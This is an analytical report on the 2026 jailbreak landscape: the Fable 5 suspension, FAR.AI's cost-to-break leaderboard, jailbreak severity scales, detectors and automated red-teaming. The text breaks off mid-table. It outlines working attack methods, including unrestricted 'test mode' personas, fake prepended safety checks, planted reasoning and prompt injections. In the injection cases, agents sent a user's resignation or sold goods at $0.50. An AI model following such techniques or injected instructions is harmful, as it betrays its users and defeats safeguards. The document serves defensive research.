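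Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. It kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks.

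Researchers at Amazon found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on the afternoon of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order relied on export-control powers and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

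The government's reasons are still unclear. According to Anthropic, the official letter didn't detail the national security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from an American non-profit, attributes the order to concern about the model's hacking abilities and says that Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted it. When the government lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. These statements don't show whether officials thought the bypass was dangerous in itself or feared that it would lead to worse ones.

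Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor mainly by comparing the model with weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing leading models almost entirely.

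The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do, because the flaws were simple enough for weaker models to find. Someone would have to try the same prompts on harder code to learn whether the prompts could get Fable 5 to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such abilities, but does not describe such a test.

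After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, which also makes the exploit code harder to dismiss.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
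| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | allow |

Finding simple flaws falls in the third category and writing exploits in the second, so Amazon's technique seems to have bypassed a restriction that Anthropic intended to enforce, even if the output was of little use to an attacker. Anthropic still describes that output as routine defensive work.

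### The new classifier and its false positives

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

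When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, so the fix does little to stop an attacker who wants only that kind of help. It is more useful for stopping attackers from using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. People who use the model all day would notice even a small increase. If a programmer sends 200 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them, one more request a day goes to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. This is less disruptive than a refusal, and it makes a strict classifier less harmful to Anthropic's business, because the user still gets an answer.

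Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety, Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

OpenAI was negotiating with the government too. On 26 June, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the default. Both companies wanted clear rules for future releases, which would require a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

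### What it costs to break each model

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, soon after its return. Their leaderboard compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Because they ran the same attacks on every model, the comparison is much fairer than one based on developers' own reports.

The 67 building blocks in their toolkit are of four kinds:

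- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document for the model to fill
- 21 additions that make the model more likely to comply, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image, for example
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

A program combines one core strategy with any number of additions and, optionally, a transformation and a follow-up. It uses at most one transformation because models often can't understand text that has been transformed several times. The researchers generated 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same parts.

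Timm and colleagues tested these attacks in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests in each domain asked for technical details with little innocent use, and the other half were openly harmful. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack that reached the 75% threshold in any one domain counted as universal.

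| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's results are more alarming. Of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5, 77% were universal in at least one domain, so an attacker with similar experience would barely need to search for one. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model or domain.

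Expert attacks tended to succeed most often in the same domains and against the same models as random attacks. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find new ones. If so, developers can use a cheap random search to learn which domains need work before they pay for experts.

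A newer model was not necessarily safer. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none in any of the five domains. Timm and colleagues credit the two companies' work over more than a year on several layers of safeguards. Their explanation agrees with the AI Security Institute's view that protection depends heavily on how much a developer has invested in each subject.

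### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 may be variations on the same few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first one.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
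|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The two methods can give very different prices. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the estimate for a first success is $206. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, so the ranking of models is more informative than the exact prices. The announcement also says that an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to develop, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for it in biology.

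The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker should expect to spend. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks in the whole pool would. Timm and colleagues calculate the bound from that limit. The figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the bound without any change in the models.

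FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor and warns that a model may be insecure even if the test found no universal jailbreak for it. The researchers left out adaptive attacks and did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. Experts who reviewed the technical requests disagreed about some chemistry and explosives requests, because those could have legitimate uses. Timm and colleagues think this had little effect on the results, since the models nearly always identified the requests as harmful.

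The test also favours cautious models. All its requests were harmful, so Fable 5 loses no points on the leaderboard for the many innocent requests its classifiers block.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if the developer has reasonable, up-to-date safeguards and no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get detailed help with the dangerous subjects in the test. The standard relies on defences that several developers already use, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A model that fails it is therefore vulnerable to attacks its competitors can already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

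FAR.AI argues for a shared standard because attackers can switch models. If Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon, they can try Grok 4.5. The argument is sound, but the leaderboard tested only hosted models, and the cheapest option may be a model it doesn't cover. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of their harmful requests and the reference answers for grading. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore matter most for dangerous tasks that freely available models can't yet do.

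### Who hears about a jailbreak

A price for a whole model doesn't help a developer decide what to do about one reported jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

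Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A lack of published jailbreaks for a model is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found any.

The Fable 5 episode led to a more open programme. When Anthropic redeployed the model, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for it and invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website that collects reports of security flaws for companies. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but note that Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports and hasn't opened a similar one for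 weapons jailbreaks.

In July, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders can't judge the claim from his announcement alone.

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by private rules, and they have an incentive to play down their failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish how long each takes to issue a fix. They base this proposal on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to cooperate. FAR.AI tests models for many developers, so Gleave has direct experience of the problem but a professional interest in more outside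 testing.

### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to find its level.

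| Axis | What the assessor judges | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | the same help is already available, or only an expert could tell the good answers from the bad |
| Breadth | how many kinds of attack or target the same technique covers | the technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | how little work and skill with AI models an attacker needs once they know the technique | the attacker must write complex prompts and retry often |
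| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can learn the technique | finding it takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret |

If capability gain scores zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise. The assessor might do so if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was unreliable, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic says it will start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to a power grid.

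A hypothetical jailbreak shows how the scoring works. A researcher spends four months finding a prompt that gets a model to discover critical flaws in banking software as well as a top expert could. No other tool can find these flaws. The technique works on several types of flaw, but it doesn't work for writing malware or stealing data. A single prompt is enough, and the model does nearly all the work. At first, the researcher tells only the developer. Later, someone posts the prompt online, and a year after that, free models can find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

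| Axis | Only the developer knows | The prompt is online | Free models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | intermediate | intermediate | not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | high | high | not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | maximum | not needed |
| Result | provisional level based on the total | higher total, so the same level or a higher one | CJS-0 |

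The prompt and the jailbroken model's answers are the same in all three columns. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero now because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

This approach makes sense for deciding which reports are urgent, but it makes one developer's scores depend on other companies' products. An assessor also has to decide whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if it gives the same help only when jailbroken. If it counts, weak safeguards on one model would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on all the others.

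The scale also reflects Anthropic's side of its dispute with the government. If the company is right that many weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and be classed as informational. An official worried about what else the technique could obtain might test it beyond the answers in the report and give it a higher score.

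The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy them, much like Anthropic's draft. Support from an industry group could help companies compare reports, but it would not meet the demand for independent grading if each developer still scored its own jailbreaks.

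### Misuse scores at the end of 2026

By December, outsiders could also look up how well many models resisted jailbreaks. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. The table gives its results for three models from November. The last column shows the calculated number of attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of success if attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

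| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Attempts for an even chance (chemical, biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50, 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30, 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12, 11 |

In practice, some requests are much harder than others, so the numbers of attempts are only a rough guide.

All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. FAR.AI's random search had found the opposite for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with universal jailbreaks in chemistry but none in biology. The tests used different models, requests and definitions of success, so these results don't necessarily conflict, and a score from one leaderboard can't be converted into a price on the other.

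On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that, unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, also measures excessive caution. It tests models with harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.

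The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis designed to check whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without safety filters. A determined attacker would use each kind this way, but a closed model's score can therefore reflect outside filters as well as training, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training.

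The index's first version focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes it easier to agree on the right answer, but it leaves out the problem at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute, in which Amazon's researchers had asked for help that defenders use every day and attackers also want. A model could score well on the index and still handle such requests badly.

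### Anthropic pauses general releases

At the end of November, Anthropic judged that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for its next, more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

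A more capable model can give an attacker more dangerous help, so a jailbreak of the same breadth and difficulty does more harm. On the severity scale, the capability gain score rises even if the other three scores stay the same. The decision therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers had become worse since July, when Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks. A developer has to keep improving its safeguards as its models become more capable, just to keep the risk from jailbreaks constant.

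According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. But the passage about the pause includes no target for the classifiers, such as a block rate, a false-positive rate or a number of expert hours. Without one, people outside the company can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or check whether they are ready when releases resume.

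## How quickly defences followed each attack, and where they came first

Developers can often block a published jailbreak within days, but stopping the whole attack family takes far longer. A single figure for defence lag hides the difference, so this comparison uses three:

- The prompt lag lasts until one known prompt stops working.
- The family lag lasts until a whole attack family stops working on the best-defended systems.
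- The adoption lag lasts until other developers use the same defence.

The table gives the earliest well-documented dates for six families. Earlier examples may exist.

| Family | First publication | First published defence | First reported deployment | What still works in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | December 2022 | 2023: a reminder to act responsibly, added to the user's prompt | December 2022: ChatGPT began refusing some DAN prompts | personas on weakly defended models, and as part of combined attacks |
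| Languages and codes | July 2023 (Base64), October 2023 (low-resource languages) | October 2023: training on translated safety examples | unknown | ciphers, and some languages with little safety training |
| Gradient-guided search | July 2023 | August 2023: perplexity filter | unknown | improved searches on open-weight models |
| Many examples | April 2024 | April 2024: warnings around the prompt | by April 2024, at Anthropic | unknown for leading hosted models |
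| Multi-turn | April 2024 (Crescendo) | November 2024: filter retrained on examples | unknown | long conversations, even with some leading hosted models |
| Tools | February 2023 | 2024: training models to rank instructions by source | unknown | hidden instructions, though they rarely work on the best models |

Published defences came quickly, partly because researchers often present an attack and a remedy in the same paper, as they did for low-resource languages and many-shot jailbreaking. But publication did not necessarily protect users, and most deployment dates are unknown because companies rarely announce what they have changed. Published defences can also fail quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers publicly broke the circuit breakers defence within hours of its release.

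No family of attacks has stopped working completely, but attacks in low-resource languages have come closest. By late 2025, about two years after the first papers, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages had almost disappeared in several leading hosted models, though only for the larger low-resource languages that researchers tested. Ready-made GCG suffixes nearly stopped working on GPT-4 within about six months, but attackers soon had programs that wrote readable prompts instead.

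### Blocking one known prompt

Defences follow fastest when someone reports a flaw privately and the developer controls the whole product. In July 2025, testers at the US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

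Engineers can fix a fault in ordinary software quickly because they can find and correct it exactly. A model's tendency to follow a persona is harder to remove, and a fix protects users only once they get the new version of the model.

Developers who used the default version of GPT-3.5 had a more vulnerable model for about three months after a better-protected one was available. In *JailbreakRadar*'s fortnightly tests, most attacks became less effective on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched the default for developers from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. Shen and colleagues had already found that popular role-play prompts mostly failed on the November 2023 version.

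### A detector that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues tested how well a separate detector could keep up with new jailbreaks. They used a dataset called JailbreaksOverTime, which contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but most of the jailbreaks were simulated. About 900 came from places such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 reused only 76 exploits from JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random, favouring either those with the most votes, to imitate novices, or those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They attached a different harmful question to each.

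Without updates, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. The researchers therefore tried self-labelling, which needs no human labelling after the first month of training data. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trained a new detector for the following week. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better.

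Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The old detector could still catch a slightly altered prompt, and training on that prompt helped the next detector catch ones that had changed a little more. The method helped much less when the first detector was weak and updates were rare. With one week of initial data and monthly retraining, a self-labelling detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained monthly on human labels caught 99.8%.

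The dataset probably makes self-labelling look safer than it would be in a real service. One in six of its prompts is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. When Piet and colleagues searched the real conversations, they found only 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 prompts. With jailbreaks that rare, the same false-positive rate would mean that more than a quarter of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks were harmless, and the detector would learn to block others like them. The true share of jailbreaks may be somewhat higher, because the researchers looked only at prompts that had produced a toxic answer.

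### Testing what a suspicious prompt does

Self-labelling can't correct the detector if an attack is so unfamiliar that the detector labels it harmless from the start. For such attacks, Piet and colleagues try a suspected exploit on other harmful questions, a method they call active monitoring.

The system examines only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. It tests each exploit on a small open-weight model, using ten questions, each on a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the exploit as a reusable jailbreak. A story written to get one particular answer usually fails this test because the model keeps returning to the original subject.

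On the main dataset, active monitoring did worse than the self-labelling detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. But it did much better than the detector on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts, compared with 14% for the detector. For AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks from hand-written ones, the figures were 51% and 10%.

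The drawback is that the model has to give at least one harmful answer before the system starts to investigate. Active monitoring may also miss exploits that only a more capable model can understand, such as a hard cipher, because it tests them on a small model.

Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. They also built the dataset from human-written prompts, because computer-generated attacks were rarer and took more expertise. Those choices made sense for 2023, when many people copied ready-made prompts, but they may partly explain why the jailbreaks changed so slowly.

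An adaptive attacker could reword a prompt until the detector labelled it harmless, and the detector would then train on that mistake. A detector that reads one prompt at a time may also miss a multi-turn attack, because each message may look harmless on its own. The 0.3% miss rate is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep up with copied prompts, but weak evidence about skilled attackers.

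### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from a single example of a new attack. They used six kinds of attack, including PAIR, Crescendo, ciphers and many-shot jailbreaking. For each kind, a language model summarised how the example worked and wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an input filter on these variants and a set of harmless prompts.

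They also tested a version of each attack that the filter had not seen. For instance, if the original example used a Caesar cipher, the new version used Morse code. The table shows the average results for GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

| Attack | Reduction in success rate after one example of each attack |
|---|---|
| Same attack, new harmful requests | 99.6% (more than 240-fold) |
| Unseen version of the attack | 93.6% (more than 15-fold) |

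When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. With 1,000 generated variants per attack, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Generating more variants helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

The researchers also had a model write rules that blocked particular patterns of words. They worked well on the attacks they were written for, but much less well on the unseen versions. OpenAI's apparent wording block of November 2023 had a similar weakness, since a few misspellings were often enough to get past it.

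Retraining the filter barely increased refusals of harmless prompts. The increase would probably be larger on other harmless prompts, because those used for training and testing came from the same collection. The unseen attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to get around the retrained filter. Even after a 15-fold reduction, a persistent attacker could still succeed, because an attack that used to work on 30% of attempts would still work on 2%, or one in 50.

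With this method, finding the first example may take longer than building the defence. In 2023, one group of jailbreaks circulated on Discord for 109 days before reaching public websites. By contrast, Anthropic had a new classifier within weeks of the Fable 5 report in June 2026. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties and monitoring to find new attacks sooner. They also warn that a quick response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

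### Which attacks get through several filters

*JailbreakRadar* tested 17 existing attacks against eight defences, both individually and combined, and the results help explain why some families of attack last longer than others. The table shows average success rates for seven of the attacks. Most of the averages cover nine models, but GCG's covers only the five open-weight models, because GCG needs access to a model's parameters.

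| Attack | No added defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, an amoral persona from JailbreakChat | 62% | 0% | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| LAA, a random search that starts from a hand-written prompt | 87% | 0% | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 64% | 33% | 16% |
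| TAP | 65% | 59% | 65% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack, which uses harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 63% | 41% | 36% |

LAA was the most successful attack without added defences, but Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, stopped it completely. LAA's prompts all come from similar hand-written text, so they are easy to recognise. PAIR and TAP write new, readable prompts for every request, so their prompts share much less text that a filter could recognise. A developer who blocks the best-known prompts may therefore see attack success fall sharply while the most adaptable attacks still work.

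The remaining success rates are hard to interpret because the models answered an average of 42% of the questions without any attack. Some of the answers that got past the filters may have been to questions the models would have answered anyway. Using all eight defences would also combine their false positives. If each one independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, together they would block nearly 8%.

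### Defences that other developers did not adopt

The same study gives an example of the adoption lag. AIM had been one of the three top-voted prompts on JailbreakChat, so every developer could have known about it. It succeeded on 13% of questions with Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, and on none with Llama 3, released in April 2024. But it succeeded on every question with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

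Llama 3 even refused questions with the AIM jailbreak attached that it would answer when asked plainly, apparently because it had learned to treat the jailbreak itself as a reason to refuse. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are both open-weight models, so developers who publish a model's weights can still train it to resist known prompts before release.

DeepSeek had further warning in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and that all of them worked.

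*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found much the same problem more than a year later. In May 2026, the FAR.AI researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on every request without any changes, and took about 15 minutes of work.

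That jailbreak used the story that the model was in a developer test mode with no restrictions, which was almost the same story as in the top prompt on JailbreakChat in June 2023. Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One used a made-up user with special authorisation and took about 45 minutes to develop. The other took about two and a half hours and placed a fake safety check at the start of the model's answer, so the model appeared to have already approved the request. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

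The researchers ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. Open weights therefore don't explain why the old jailbreak still worked there.

Open weights make a weakness permanent in copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, for example, can't change or delete copies of its models on other people's computers. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the vulnerable one can keep it, and the same jailbreak will continue to work. A developer's best chance to protect an open-weight model is therefore before release.

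Adoption of defences is uneven among hosted models too. Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers in January 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that about 18 months later, FAR.AI could still break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. On those two models, the random search failed only in biology, where their developers may have strengthened defences first.

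### Defences built before an attack appeared

Developers can also search for attacks themselves and train their models on what they find before anyone else discovers it. *PIPETTE* (2026) says this is common practice for prompt injection because writing enough attacks by hand would take too long.

OpenAI used this approach for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Before choosing its final attack, the model can test versions in a simulator and see the agent's private reasoning and actions. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage in finding attacks.

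In one test, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and had given it to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025.

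OpenAI did not publish a success rate for attacks on the new version, so it is unclear how much the training helped. OpenAI had been working on the agent's security long before Atlas launched in October, but Fortune (2025) reported that users demonstrated successful injections soon after the launch. In one, the agent clicked a button on a web page that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard. The user might later paste the link without noticing. OpenAI has not said whether it was already using its trained attacker at launch.

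By July 2026, OpenAI had a much larger version. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play training, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve together. The attacker gets a reward when a defender follows a valid injection, and the defenders get rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent main models.

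Attackers trained in this way tend to repeat themselves. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Using several defenders prevented this, and the attacker learned to look for each one's weakness.

GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had in scenarios from the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues. It also worked outside a simulation, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 by posing as a trusted administrator. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100, offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

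One of GPT-Red's best attacks planted text that looked like the target model's own reasoning, so the target treated the attacker's instructions as conclusions it had already reached. An outside team independently discovered the same attack at about the same time, so OpenAI may have had little or no head start in defending against it.

The results of training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks depended heavily on the test:

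| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 contest | none worked |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | fewer than 4% worked |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% worked, depending on the test |

The first result is weak evidence about new attacks, because people had written those prompts for older models. The last is more informative, since it covers attacks and tasks harder than those GPT-5.6 had trained on. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red still broke every model up to GPT-5.5. Each round of training seems to have made this family of attacks harder to carry out without stopping it.

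Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. One possible reason is that its training rules usually let it change only one tool result or a few files, while a real attacker might control several web pages at once.

Automated searches for jailbreaks have missed attacks too, including the cyber jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 before its launch. OpenAI planned to continue its automated search after release.

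## Which patterns would have forecast the next attack

A developer who knows roughly what attackers will try next can start on a defence before the first report arrives. The history of jailbreaks suggests five simple rules for guessing:

- New abilities: each new ability or type of input soon gets its own attack.
- Automation: programs take over attacks that people first carried out by hand.
- Weakest target: attackers move to the least defended language, subject or model.
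- Recombination: old techniques return in combination.
- Investment: attacks become more expensive only where developers invest in defence.

Finding rules that fit known events is easy, so the table dates each rule from when published evidence first supported it and scores it only on later events.

| Rule | Could have been stated by | What it implied | What happened afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
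| New abilities | July 2023, from the work of Wei and colleagues | attacks through long prompts, speech and whatever else models learned to handle | attacks through long prompts, speech and visible reasoning, each within a year of the ability's release | hit |
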